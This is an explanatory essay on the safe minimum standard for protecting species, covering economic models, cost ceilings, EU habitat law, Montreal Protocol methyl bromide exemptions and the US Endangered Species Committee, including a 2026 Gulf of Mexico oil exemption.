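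To allow for surprises, the economist Charles Perrings proposed that decision-makers use expected values for the effects they understand and, for the rest, add the largest loss they find believable. If a factory's expected damage to fishing is 2, and the largest believable loss from a species it might destroy is 100, they would count its environmental damage as 102. Bishop and Scott object that decision-makers would still need to know the payoffs. They also point out that what people find believable may change a great deal, which is a reason to give more weight to avoiding irreversible losses.

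Bishop and Scott suggest treating the safe minimum standard as a rule of thumb that officials can fall back on when a species is in danger. Herbert Simon had argued that people can't solve most real problems completely and have to work with simplified versions, and the standard would be one such simplification. This claim is more modest than the ones based on game theory, and easier to accept. But a rule of thumb needs a record of working better than the alternatives, and Bishop and Scott offer none. They also say that a theory of decisions under nescience has yet to be developed.

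### A case based on expected welfare

Margolis and Nævdal instead asked whether a planner who maximises expected welfare might still choose to keep a safe minimum standard. Farmer and Randall had argued that no single objective could yield both the standard and the ordinary policy it overrides. Margolis and Nævdal first circulated their paper in 2004 and published it in *Environmental and Resource Economics* in 2008.

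In a hypothetical case, factories pollute a lake. A catastrophe can happen only when pollution is above a certain threshold. It can then happen at any time, and its chance per year, called the hazard, rises with the amount of pollution. The planner has to decide whether to let pollution rise past the threshold.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x̄ | Pollution at the edge of the safe region |
| u0 | Yearly emissions if nobody restricts them |
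| δ | Share of the pollution that disappears each year |
| s = u0 − δx̄ | Cut in emissions needed to hold pollution at the edge |
| c | How steeply the cost of cuts rises; a cut of s costs c·s²/2 a year |
| r | Yearly discount rate |
| λ1 | How fast the hazard rises with pollution just beyond the edge |
| A | Yearly loss, lasting for ever, after a catastrophe |
| A* | Value of A at which stopping at the edge becomes worthwhile |

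The model gives

A* = c·s·r(r + δ)/λ1 + c·s²/2

The formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from letting one small extra unit of pollution into the lake.

1. The planner saves c·s, the cost of the last unit cut.
2. The extra unit raises the hazard by λ1. This effect fades at rate δ and the planner discounts it at rate r, so over all future years it adds up to λ1/(r + δ).
3. A catastrophe would cost A a year for ever, but society would then stop paying for cuts, because there would be nothing left to protect. The net loss in today's terms is (A − c·s²/2)/r.
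4. Setting the saving equal to the extra hazard multiplied by the net loss, and solving for A, gives A*.

With c = s = 1, r = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, stopping at the edge costs 0.5 a year. If λ1 is 0.01, A* is 0.65, slightly more than the yearly cost. If λ1 is 0.0001, A* is 15.5, or 31 times the yearly cost. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% reduces the second figure from 15.5 to 3.5, so the result still depends on the disputed question of how much weight to give future people.

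The hazard in the model also has a curved part, λ0(x − x̄)², where x is the current level of pollution. The formula omits λ0 because the planner is considering the first small step past the edge. If that step is ten times smaller, the money saved and the hazard from λ1 are both ten times smaller, but the hazard from λ0 is a hundred times smaller. For a tiny step, only the slope at the edge matters. If the slope is zero, the first step is always worth taking and A* is infinite, even if the hazard rises sharply further out. Margolis and Nævdal point out that the best policy may still be to stop very close to the edge.

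The planner only needs to know lower bounds for A and λ1, because A* falls as λ1 rises. Suppose scientists are confident that λ1 is at least 0.001, which makes A* at most 2, and that the loss from a catastrophe, A, is at least 3 a year. The loss then exceeds A* whatever the true values are, and the planner can adopt the standard without further research. If the standard were not worthwhile, the planner would need the actual values or their probabilities to work out the best policy.

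The same condition gives a cost ceiling. The planner can justify the standard as long as

c·s²/2 ≤ A − c·s·r(r + δ)/λ1

using the lower bounds for A and λ1. With bounds of 3 and 0.001, this allows a cut of up to about 1.37, which costs about 0.94 a year. Bishop had left "unacceptably large" for society to define, whereas here the limit follows from estimates of the danger. A cost above 0.94 doesn't prove that the standard is a mistake, though, because the true danger may be greater than the lower bounds.

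### What the model assumes

Margolis and Nævdal describe their result as covering true uncertainty in Knight's sense, but this somewhat overstates it, because the planner needs a lower bound for λ1 that is above zero, and someone with no experience of the danger may have no grounds for one. The planner also has to know the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions. The model assumes that the catastrophe is irreversible and can happen only once, and that pollution starts at a safe level. A background risk that people can't influence doesn't affect the condition.

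The formula also compares stopping at the edge only with small steps beyond it. Suppose λ1 is 0.01, λ0 is zero and A is 0.65, so the planner is at A*. If society gave up all cuts and waited for the catastrophe, the expected cost would be about 14.9 in today's terms, compared with 16.7 for staying at the edge forever. Staying would cost less only if A were at least 0.73. The gap is small here, but it would be much larger if the hazard levelled off soon after the edge, so a planner should check large steps too.

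People rarely know where the edge is, which is a more serious difficulty. Margolis and Nævdal suggest treating the lowest level at which risk might begin as the edge and adjusting the hazard to match. But suppose the true edge is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 10 units wide, and the hazard rises by 0.01 for each unit beyond it. A planner who goes one unit into the range has a 10% chance of crossing the edge and, if so, overshoots it by half a unit on average, so the expected hazard is 0.0005. A tenth of a unit into the range, it is only 0.000005. The slope of the expected hazard is zero at the start of the range, which makes A* infinite, so a planner who maximises welfare would go at least slightly into the range. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted people to stay out of the critical zone because they could not locate the threshold. The model supports stopping at a known edge much better than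 it supports staying out of a zone where the edge might be.

Sometimes the point where risk begins is easy to identify because the law sets it. Under the U.S. Clean Air Act, local authorities risk losing control over economic development policy if average pollution exceeds a federal limit. Margolis and Nævdal argue that it may then be best for a state to hold its polluters to that limit, even if the federal government should have written the law differently.

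Nævdal (2013), in *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)*, extends the rule to any field in which an action can lead to catastrophe and people can sort actions into risky and non-risky ones, and says they should then choose from the non-risky ones. Using the rule therefore depends mainly on whether a safe region exists, and it is doubtful whether AI development has one.

### Agreement among moral theories

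Another way to justify the standard is to show that people with different values would accept it. Randall had defended it on utilitarian, contractual and duty-based grounds. According to Margolis and Nævdal, Farmer and Randall then showed in 1998 that safe minimum standards are a common feature of agreements among citizens with different moral views. Bishop and Scott report that Farmer and Randall considered an economy on course to run down a resource "vital to decent human survival".

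This argument doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities or on settling which moral theory is right, which is an advantage in a democracy. But it supports less protection than it seems to. Suppose three citizens all favour a standard, but one would give it up at a cost of 2, another at 10 and the third at 40. All three agree on protection only while it costs less than 2, and between 2 and 40 they have to bargain.

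People who support the standard for different reasons may also want different kinds of rule. Rolfe points out that someone who supports it as a defence against short-sightedness needs it to be very inflexible, because short-sighted people will always find evidence for an exception. Someone who supports it as a response to ignorance should want it to change as evidence arrives. They could therefore support the same law but disagree about requests for exemptions.

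### The duties of trustees

In 1999, Antony Scott, Bishop's co-author, looked for guidance in the law of trusts. People often say they hold the earth in trust for later generations. A trustee manages property for someone else, and American courts have spent more than a century working out how careful a trustee must be. Bishop and Scott summarise Scott's argument.

Courts expect trustees to take fewer risks with other people's property than they might with their own. The Bogerts explain in a leading treatise on trusts that a trustee can't satisfy a court by showing only the prudence of a businessman engaged in trade or speculation. In 1950 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a trustee's primary duty as "the preservation of the assets of the trust" and the safety of its principal. Most states have similar language in their statutes. Bishop and Scott infer that people who see themselves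 as trustees for the future should give high priority to conserving what they hold, even if this means slower growth.

Future people can't consent to the risk of losing a species, just as a child can't approve a trustee's investments. This analogy explains why a society might be more cautious about a species than an individual would be about a private gamble, and why caution might be right even when gambling has a higher expected value.

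It is less clear what a trustee has to preserve. Trustees usually protect the value of a fund and may sell one asset to buy another, which is closer to weak sustainability than to a standard for each species. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most American states have adopted, goes further by letting trustees weigh risk against return across a whole portfolio. The trustee analogy therefore works best for assets that have no substitute.

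Trusts often have both living and future beneficiaries, and a trustee can't leave the living destitute to keep the capital intact. This fits a bounded rule better than one that gives preservation strict priority. The person who sets up a trust can specify how much the living may spend. Nobody has written such terms for the natural world, so people alive today have to decide the limit on what they must give up to preserve it, even though they are among those who gain from setting that limit low.

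## What makes a cost intolerable, and who decides?

Bishop left society to decide when a safe minimum standard costs too much, and his successors have not been much more exact. Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, set the limit at social costs that are "somehow 'intolerable'". Critics can fairly object that a developer can't predict from this whether a project will earn an exception, and that an official who wants to grant one can always call the cost of refusing intolerable.

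Courts can apply a word as loose as "reasonable" because they have settled its meaning over thousands of similar cases. Governments rarely have to decide whether saving a species costs too much, so they have few precedents. Economists and lawmakers have looked for something easier to check, such as a percentage of output, a ratio of cost to benefit, a limit on the cost to any one group, or a demanding procedure.

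### A share of the regional economy

Before the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service designates critical habitat, meaning areas with the features a listed species needs, it must study the economic effects. It may leave out an area if the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of including it. In the 1990s, economists estimated these effects for two river systems in the Southwest. *The Endangered Species Act and Critical Habitat Designation* (Watts, Noonan and colleagues, 1997) describes the results, and Berrens and his colleagues present the same two cases as rare practical examples of a safe minimum standard.

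The larger study covered four fish species, about 2,200 miles of the Colorado River and its tributaries, and seven states with a combined output of about $1.3 trillion a year. The other covered two species in 160 miles of the Virgin River. That river runs through a fast-growing region that included Las Vegas and St. George, Utah, and produced $28 billion a year.

The researchers started with what the fish needed. The Colorado species breed when the river is high in spring, but dam operators had been storing the spring flood and releasing it to generate electricity at times of peak demand. Changing the releases would reduce hydropower and leave the river too high or too low for rafting in some weeks. The researchers showed rafting companies charts of the new flows and asked how their business would suffer. Upstream states would also have to leave more water in the river, much of which farmers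 in California could use.

Input-output models then traced these changes through the rest of the economy:

X = (I − A)⁻¹Y

Y is what final customers buy from each industry, X is each industry's total output, I is the identity matrix, and A is what each industry buys from itself and the others per dollar of its output. Suppose an economy has one industry, which uses 20 cents' worth of its own product for every dollar it produces. A is then 0.2, and the industry must produce 1/(1 − 0.2), or $1.25, for every $1 that final customers buy. If their purchases fall by $1 million, output falls by $1.25 million.

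Input-output models hold fixed the mix of things each industry buys. For the Colorado, the researchers also built a computable general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust and workers can move between industries. Both studies compared futures with and without protection for the fish, up to 2020 for the Colorado and 2040 for the Virgin, and discounted the differences at 3 percent.

The Virgin study had two scenarios. In the construction scenario, water authorities build planned projects earlier and farmers give up irrigation sooner. In the conservation scenario, residents also save water, and use around St. George falls from 465 gallons per person per day to about 260, roughly the level in Phoenix.

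| Area | Change in output, present value, $ million | Share of baseline output |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado basin, seven states | +129.4 | +0.0003% |
| California | +335.0 | +0.0013% |
| New Mexico | −245.5 | −0.028% |
| Virgin region, construction | −59.8 | about −0.01% |
| Virgin region, conservation | −20.9 | less than 0.01% |
| Washington County, Utah, construction | −47.5 | about −0.16% |
| Washington County, Utah, conservation | −13.7 | about −0.05% |

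The percentages for the Virgin differ from the published ones because Watts and colleagues seem to have printed fractions as percentages. They give Washington County's loss in the construction scenario as 0.0016 percent, but $47.5 million is 0.0016 percent of about $3 trillion, more than twice what the whole region would produce in 45 years at $28 billion a year.

The effects on jobs were also tiny. In the Virgin River conservation scenario, average employment fell by four people. In the Colorado basin, employment rose by 0.0015 percent if the power stations built to replace lost hydropower used idle capacity, and fell by 0.0010 percent if they drew resources from other projects.

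The researchers had recommended excluding habitat only if protection would change total economic activity by 1 percent. No effect came near that threshold, and the Service designated all the habitat it had proposed.

Officials can fix a percentage like this before they see any project, and they don't have to put a price on the fish. But the result depends heavily on where they draw the region's boundary. One percent of the Colorado basin's output is $13 billion a year, nearly half of what the whole Virgin region produced, so a cost that would devastate the smaller region could count as tolerable in the larger one. For the northern spotted owl, officials used a much narrower test, the change in logging jobs in each county, and excluded about 40 percent of the proposed habitat. Watts and colleagues think a broader model might have kept some of that habitat in, but they acknowledge this is uncertain.

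The result also depends on which costs analysts count. Some of the Colorado fish had been on the endangered list for 26 years, so the analysts attributed only 10 percent of the total cost of listing and habitat protection to the habitat decision. They attributed half for the Virgin River. McCoy argues in *The Costs and Benefits of Critical Habitat Designation* that federal agencies underestimate the cost of critical habitat because they assume that listing already provides most of the protection. Counting every cost would not have changed the conclusion for these rivers, since even ten times New Mexico's loss is only 0.28 percent, but it could matter in a closer case.

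Officials should compare the ceiling with the cost of the cheapest way to protect the fish, as Ciriacy-Wantrup's least-cost rule implies. For the two Virgin scenarios, Watts and colleagues estimate that by 2020 construction would cost water users about $3.5 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for conservation. If officials used the higher figure, a water authority could obtain an exemption by proposing expensive reservoirs.

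### Gross disproportion and net cost

Unlike a percentage of output, the cost limit in British safety law depends on how much the protected thing might be worth. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, employers have had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Regulators have used ratios of cost to benefit of roughly 2 to 10, with higher ratios for greater risks. At a ratio of 3, a company has to spend up to £3 million to prevent expected harm worth £1 million.

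This works for mines because regulators have accident records and an agreed value for preventing a death. It helps much less with a species, because if nobody can estimate the value of a fish to within a factor of 100, multiplying the estimate by 3 does little to establish whether the cost of saving it is intolerable.

The cost is also harder to measure than it seems. Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, objects that economists often count the whole benefit of the forgone development as the cost of the standard. Larger projects are then more likely to exceed the cost ceiling and escape the standard, even though they may also do the most damage. Crowards would therefore first subtract the expected benefits of preservation, leaving a net cost much like N in the account of Bishop's proviso.

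Suppose the ceiling is 50. In the table, the gross test counts the whole benefit of development as the cost, and the net test is Crowards's.

| Project | Benefit of development | Expected benefit of preservation | Gross test | Net test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry | 40 | 5 | Protect | Protect |
| Dam | 60 | 30 | Reopen | Protect |
| Three such dams | 180 | 90 | Reopen | Reopen |

Under the gross test, society stops the quarry but reopens the decision on the dam, which would do six times as much damage. Under Crowards's net test, the dam's net cost is only 30, so the river stays protected. If preservation has any expected benefit, the net test is at least as protective as the gross test with the same ceiling.

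It doesn't solve the grouping problem, though, because a developer who proposes three such dams together can still get the decision reopened.

Crowards's test also needs an estimate of the expected benefits, which advocates of the standard usually think nobody can supply. A cautious lower bound would be enough. At Tellico, analysts could measure the river's recreational value without pricing the snail darter. Seidl and Tisdell complain that Crowards turns the standard into a supplement to cost-benefit analysis. His rule is a cost-benefit test with a margin in favour of preservation, but a large enough margin still gives preservation real priority.

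### Intolerable for whom?

The Colorado basin as a whole gained slightly from protecting the fish, but New Mexico lost $245.5 million. Protecting habitat there could prevent the Navajo Tribe from expanding an irrigation project near Farmington, and the water the expansion would have used would flow downstream instead. A test based on the region's total output would not show this loss.

Hampicke asked for whom a cost is unacceptable. He argued that future generations only seem to demand sacrifices from the present one, and that "in reality they ask for a fairer redistribution". The Colorado figures support him. California gained $335 million, so it could have made up New Mexico's loss and kept almost $90 million. These are changes in output rather than income, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the burden on New Mexico was a problem of who bore the loss. The argument is weaker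 when protection makes a society poorer overall, because redistribution can only spread the loss.

Berrens, McKee and Farmer (1999), in *Incorporating distributional considerations in the safe minimum standard approach*, want officials to consider who bears the cost when they decide whether it is intolerable. A simple rule that lifted the standard whenever a community stood to lose more than, say, 5 percent of its income would be easy for developers to exploit, because serious protection will often cost some small group that much.

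When a loss falls mainly on a few people, compensating them would be better than relaxing the standard. The standard would then be relaxed only if the total cost was too high or nobody could compensate the people who lost most. This follows Ciriacy-Wantrup, who preferred to change who paid rather than weaken the protection.

### A procedure with conditions

Randall's "serious and searching" process and the committee that Congress created to consider exemptions from the Endangered Species Act both rely on a procedure instead of a number. A procedure can take account of things that no formula includes, but it doesn't limit what the decision-makers may do, so officials who want a dam can still build it after months of deliberation. The European Union and the countries that protect the ozone layer have therefore specified what a decision-maker must find before allowing an exception.

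The EU's 1992 Habitats Directive protects a network of sites called Natura 2000. Under Article 6(3), a national authority may approve a project only after establishing that it won't harm a site's integrity. In a 2004 ruling on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain. This is a release condition, a showing of safety that lifts a prohibition, and it doesn't take cost into account.

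The escape clause is in Article 6(4). An authority may approve a project that fails the safety test if three conditions hold:

- There is no alternative solution.
- Imperative reasons of overriding public interest, which may be social or economic, require the project.
- The country takes every compensatory measure needed to keep the network as a whole coherent.

Stricter rules apply when a project affects priority habitats or species, those in most danger of disappearing. The reasons for allowing the project must then concern human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless the country first obtains an opinion from the European Commission. The Commission can give a favourable opinion even when the reasons are largely economic. In 2000 it accepted Germany's plan to fill in part of the Mühlenberger Loch, a tidal wetland in Hamburg, to enlarge an Airbus factory.

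The directive gives no figure for an intolerable cost, and the Court has limited how far cost can justify an exception. In 2006, Portugal lost a case over a motorway through a bird-protection area at Castro Verde because it had not shown that there was no alternative route. In a 2016 case about a bridge in Dresden, the Court held that cost alone can't determine the choice between alternatives.

The directive is stricter than Bishop's rule when an alternative exists, because a country may have to choose the alternative even if it is expensive. When there is no alternative, the directive may be less strict. The authority has to find that the public interest in the project outweighs protecting the site, but not that giving up the project would be intolerable. The authority may also be part of the same government that wants the project.

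Recent EU laws have made the exception easier to use for renewable energy. An emergency regulation in December 2022 required authorities to presume that wind farms, solar plants and similar projects are in the overriding public interest and serve public health and safety. The revised Renewable Energy Directive of 2023 keeps this presumption until the EU reaches climate neutrality, although countries may restrict it to certain areas or technologies. Because health and safety are accepted reasons even where priority species are affected, the presumption also helps developers at the most strictly protected sites.

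The presumption leaves the other two conditions in place, but a temporary regulation that ran until mid-2025 also relaxed the requirement to look for alternatives. An authority could accept that there were none if no other option would provide the same capacity, with the same technology, in a similar time frame and without significantly higher costs. A company proposing a wind farm would therefore not have to consider solar panels, and cost could rule out an alternative site.

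There is a good case for some presumption, because climate change also causes irreversible losses, including the loss of species. But it replaces a judgement about each project with one about a whole class of projects, and some wind farms will do far more damage than others for the same amount of electricity.

### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests, diseases and weeds in soil before planting, but it also destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for uses that the parties accept as critical.

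The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) sets out the conditions in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). A use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country must minimise use and emissions, draw on existing stocks first and show that it is working on alternatives.

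Several bodies have to agree. In the United States, growers apply to the government each year, and the government passes on the requests that meet the criteria, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Methyl Bromide*. An international committee of experts then reviews each national request and may recommend a smaller amount, for instance if growers could use a lower dose under plastic film that keeps the gas in the soil. Finally, the parties to the treaty decide. The treaty leaves it to the country making the request to judge whether a market would suffer significant disruption, so the experts do not assess this.

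| Year | Tonnes exempted, developed countries | Tonnes exempted, developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Phase-out not yet due |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Phase-out not yet due |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Phase-out not yet due |
| 2014 | 484 | Phase-out not yet due |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The exemptions were not narrow at first. According to *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived American web page, the United States received an exemption for 9,553 tonnes in 2005, or 37 percent of its 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the exemption, although under the rules countries should use stocks first. TEAP points out that private owners may not make their stocks available and that national laws may prevent transfers.

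By 2025 only one exemption remained. In *Decision XXXVI/8*, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for a grower of young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. The island's government had banned the main chemical substitute, chloropicrin, to protect groundwater. The remaining option was to grow the plants indoors without soil. Canada decided that the extra cost of doing so did not justify further delay and promised not to apply for 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's list of exemption decisions ends with the one for 2025.

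### Why the exemptions shrank

Refusals explain only part of the decline. Between 2005 and 2013, the parties granted developed countries 80 to 96 percent of the amounts they requested each year, but the requests fell from 18,704 tonnes for 2005 to 741 tonnes for 2013. Some of this drop would probably have happened without any review, as growers found substitutes that worked.

Still, the rules gave growers a reason to look for substitutes. Each exemption covered a particular crop and year, and the committee used the last amount granted as the baseline for the next request. Countries also had to plan how to phase out their critical uses and avoid increases except in unforeseen circumstances. Refusal was likely under these rules, so a grower who put off investing in an alternative risked having neither the chemical nor a substitute.

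The committee applied the requirement to look for alternatives when it reviewed Canada's request for 2017. Tateya, a Japanese member of the committee, explains in *Methyl Bromide Overseas Circumstances* that it declined to recommend the exemption. The fumigant already in use on the island contained chloropicrin, yet tests had found none in the drinking water, and Canada had not budgeted for research on alternatives since 2014. Canada put its request on hold. According to TEAP's records, Canada eventually received its usual 5.261 tonnes for that year, so the refusal only delayed the exemption.

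The totals also leave out fumigation for quarantine and before shipping, which keeps pests from spreading through trade. The treaty exempts these uses, so they need no critical-use exemption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts them at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use exemption for that year. TEAP suspects that countries hold around 1,000 more tonnes in unreported stocks. An escape clause can therefore become very narrow while most of the harm continues under a permanent exclusion that nobody has to justify each year.

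The Habitats Directive has no comparable yearly total, so it is harder to tell how narrow its exception has stayed. It also has no annual review. Expiry dates work for methyl bromide because growers decide each season whether to fumigate, and a country can withdraw permission before the next season. They would do little to limit the damage from a motorway or a dam, since most of it happens during construction and nobody is likely to remove the project later.

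For permanent projects, the directive relies on compensation instead. A developer who has to create a new wetland has more reason to avoid damaging the old one, but this protects nature only if the new wetland performs the same ecological functions. If a project would destroy the last population of a species, compensation could not replace that population and an expiry date would come too late. Protection would then depend on how hard someone had looked for an alternative, and on whether that person wanted the project to go ahead.

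## What happened when the United States wrote the rule into law?

The Endangered Species Act came close to strict lexical priority when Congress passed it in 1973. Congress added an escape clause in 1978, so the United States has had nearly half a century of experience with a bounded version of the rule.

### A prohibition with no exceptions

Section 7 of the 1973 Act required every federal agency to make sure that nothing it carried out, paid for or authorised would "jeopardize the continued existence" of a listed species. The section didn't mention cost, and nobody had the power to excuse a project. In *TVA v. Hill*, TVA argued that Congress could not have meant this to apply to a dam that was mostly built before the snail darter was listed, especially since Congress had kept funding it. Six of the nine justices disagreed, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the wording "admits of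 no exception".

Justice Lewis Powell thought the result absurd and predicted in his dissent that Congress would change the law. Congress relaxed the strict rule less than five months after the Court had enforced it at great expense.

### What the committee has to find

Senators John Culver and Howard Baker proposed a compromise that would let a committee of senior officials exempt a project. This committee, the Endangered Species Committee, consists of the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the Army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and one person from each affected state. It is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can decide a species' fate.

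The ordinary route to the committee begins with consultation. An agency planning a project that might harm a listed species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. In the harder cases the wildlife agency issues a document called a biological opinion. If it concludes that the project would probably jeopardise a species, it must suggest any "reasonable and prudent alternatives" it can find, meaning changes that would avoid the danger. An agency that can't or won't accept them may apply for an exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out what the committee must then find:

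- The project has no reasonable and prudent alternative.
- Its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action. The Act says they must do so "clearly", and compares the project with courses that would conserve the species.
- It is of regional or national significance.
- The applicant has followed the rules and acted in good faith.

Five members have to agree, after a formal hearing, and they must attach reasonable measures to limit the harm.

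Bishop published his proviso in the same year, but his test differs from the committee's. Suppose a dam is worth 60 and another use of the valley, which would spare the fish, is worth 50. Bishop would ask whether 10 is more than society should have to bear. The committee has to ask whether 60 clearly outweighs 50 plus the value of the fish's survival. The committee's test is a cost-benefit comparison with a margin in favour of the fish, much like the one Crowards proposed. The requirement about alternatives can be stricter, since a dam with a reasonable alternative fails however much it is worth. But under the government's regulations an alternative must be economically feasible and serve the project's purpose, so cost already matters before anyone applies for an exemption.

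### Two dams and some timber

Congress told the new committee to consider two dams immediately, and ruled that both would be exempt automatically if the committee missed the deadline. The committee decided both cases on 23 January 1979.

One was Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which would supply water to a coal-fired power station and reduce the flow of the Platte River in Nebraska, where whooping cranes stop during migration. The builders had settled with Nebraska and conservation groups the month before, agreeing to limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust for the cranes' habitat. The committee largely ratified this settlement by granting an exemption on similar terms.

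The other was Tellico, where the committee unanimously refused an exemption. The members concluded that developing the valley around the river was a reasonable alternative and that the reservoir's benefits did not clearly outweigh the benefits of that alternative. They never had to decide how large a sacrifice would be intolerable, because their staff had put the measured sacrifice at only about half a million dollars a year.

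Congress had the dam finished anyway. In 1979 it used a rider on a spending bill to exempt Tellico from the Endangered Species Act and any other law that would have blocked it. Baker, who had helped create the committee, supported the rider, and President Carter signed the bill in September. An escape clause can bind agencies, but the legislature that wrote it can always make another exception. Congress made this one without any of the findings it had required of the committee less than a year earlier.

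The committee didn't grant another exemption until May 1992. The Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell timber from 44 tracts in Oregon, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had found that the sales would jeopardise the northern spotted owl. The committee exempted 13 of the tracts by five votes to two, the minimum majority required. Environmental groups alleged that White House staff had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that such contacts were illegal and ordered a hearing into the allegations. The new Clinton administration then withdrew the exemption request.

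| Year | Project | Main species at risk | Committee's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam | Whooping crane | Exempted, with conditions | Builders completed it under the settlement |
| 1979 | Tellico Dam | Snail darter | Refused | Congress exempted it |
| 1992 | 44 Oregon timber sales | Northern spotted owl | Exempted 13 | Government withdrew the request |
| 2026 | Gulf of Mexico oil and gas | Rice's whale | Exempted | Lawsuits continue |

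In its first 47 years, the committee's lasting effect was to let one dam go ahead on terms its opponents had accepted. The demanding procedure probably helps explain this. An applicant had to finish consultation, argue its case at a hearing and persuade five officials to publicly approve a possible extinction, and most agencies would rather change a project than go through that.

### A finding that replaces the others

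The 1978 amendments also included section 7(j), which nobody had used before 2026. It provides that, "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security.

On 13 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the committee, that national security required an exemption for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, reports that Hegseth pointed to Iran's efforts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and to environmental lawsuits that he thought might disrupt domestic production. All six federal officials on the committee voted for the exemption on 31 March.

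Under section 7(j), the committee doesn't have to find that no alternative exists or that the benefits of drilling outweigh the loss of a species. An ordinary exemption requires both findings, and the committee probably couldn't have made the first, because the wildlife agencies had already identified measures that avoided jeopardy and, according to the Congressional Research Service, companies had been following them.

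There is a dispute over how much of the ordinary procedure still applies. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), a conservation group, objects in its amended complaint to the government's position that the words "national security" waive the Act's procedural requirements. The Congressional Research Service says the section is unclear about whether the full process must accompany the Secretary's finding. The words "shall grant" strongly suggest that the committee can't refuse once the Secretary has made a valid finding. They are weaker grounds for skipping a hearing or a report on the harm, since the committee could hold a hearing, publish its evidence and still grant the exemption.

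The meeting was short, but accounts of its length are hard to reconcile. Particle News' *Conservation groups take Gulf ESA exemption to DC appeals court* reports a petition that put it at about 15 minutes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum* summarises a complaint alleging that the public broadcast began half an hour after the meeting did. Both could be true only if the 15 minutes covers only the part the public saw.

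Section 7(j) is an escape clause that names a decision-maker but contains almost no test. "Necessary" might imply that the Secretary should look for other ways to protect the country, but the section doesn't require this. It also requires no estimate of what protecting the species would cost and sets no cost ceiling. It gives the decision to an official whose job is defence, whereas the ordinary procedure divides it among people with different responsibilities.

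### What the exemption covers

Rice's whales live only in the Gulf, and the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 remained. In its 2025 biological opinion, the agency found that without precautions, oil and gas activities could jeopardise the species' survival, and it required measures to stop ships from striking the whales. It also identified harm to sperm whales and some sea turtles.

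With a population this small, a single death matters. American regulators use a standard formula, under a separate law on marine mammals, for the number of animals that people can kill each year while still letting a population recover:

limit = N × (R/2) × F

N is a cautious estimate of the population, R is its fastest likely growth rate, and F is a safety factor. For Rice's whale, N is 34 rather than 51 because the count is uncertain, R is 4 percent, and F is 0.1. The limit is therefore about 0.07 whales a year, or one every 15 years.

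The exemption covers all existing leases in the area and new ones issued through 2029, and the biological opinion it displaces assumed that a lease could last 40 years. Drilling in the late 2060s could therefore still be exempt because of Hegseth's wartime finding. Exemptions are permanent unless certain conditions arise, so nobody has to renew this one if the war ends or oil becomes cheap, whereas farmers who wanted methyl bromide had to apply again every year.

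For the covered activities, government agencies no longer have to consult or avoid jeopardising species, and companies don't violate the Act if they accidentally kill protected animals. Some safeguards remain, but sources describe them differently. The Congressional Research Service says the committee kept protective measures that the offshore regulators had required before consultation. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) says the order preserves avoidance and minimisation measures included in the wildlife agencies' consultation documents. The second description sounds broader, but the two may refer to the same measures, because a biological opinion normally describes the precautions a regulator has already planned. The difference matters most for the ship-strike measures that the fisheries agency added. The marine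 mammal law still applies, but how it will interact with the exemption is unsettled.

### Was the Act limiting oil production?

The Gulf produces about 2 million barrels of oil a day, almost 15 percent of the American total, so a real threat to its output would be serious, but the evidence that the Act was causing one is thin. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* says that officials had denied no permits and rejected no development plans because of the Act, and that drillers had recently told a federal court that the existing safeguards weren't disrupting their operations. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents some of the plaintiffs, so it has a stake in the dispute. But Hegseth's reported argument was mainly about what courts might do later, and the statement Earthjustice attributes to the drillers runs against their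 own side's interest.

The best evidence for Hegseth's position comes from 2024, when a judge in Maryland struck down the previous biological opinion because of flaws in its analysis, with effect from that December. The industry warned that a gap before the next opinion could "halt or seriously slow" all Gulf operations. The deadline was extended to May 2025, and the fisheries agency finished the new opinion in time to avoid a gap. Litigation could therefore put production at risk, but in this case a short extension removed that risk.

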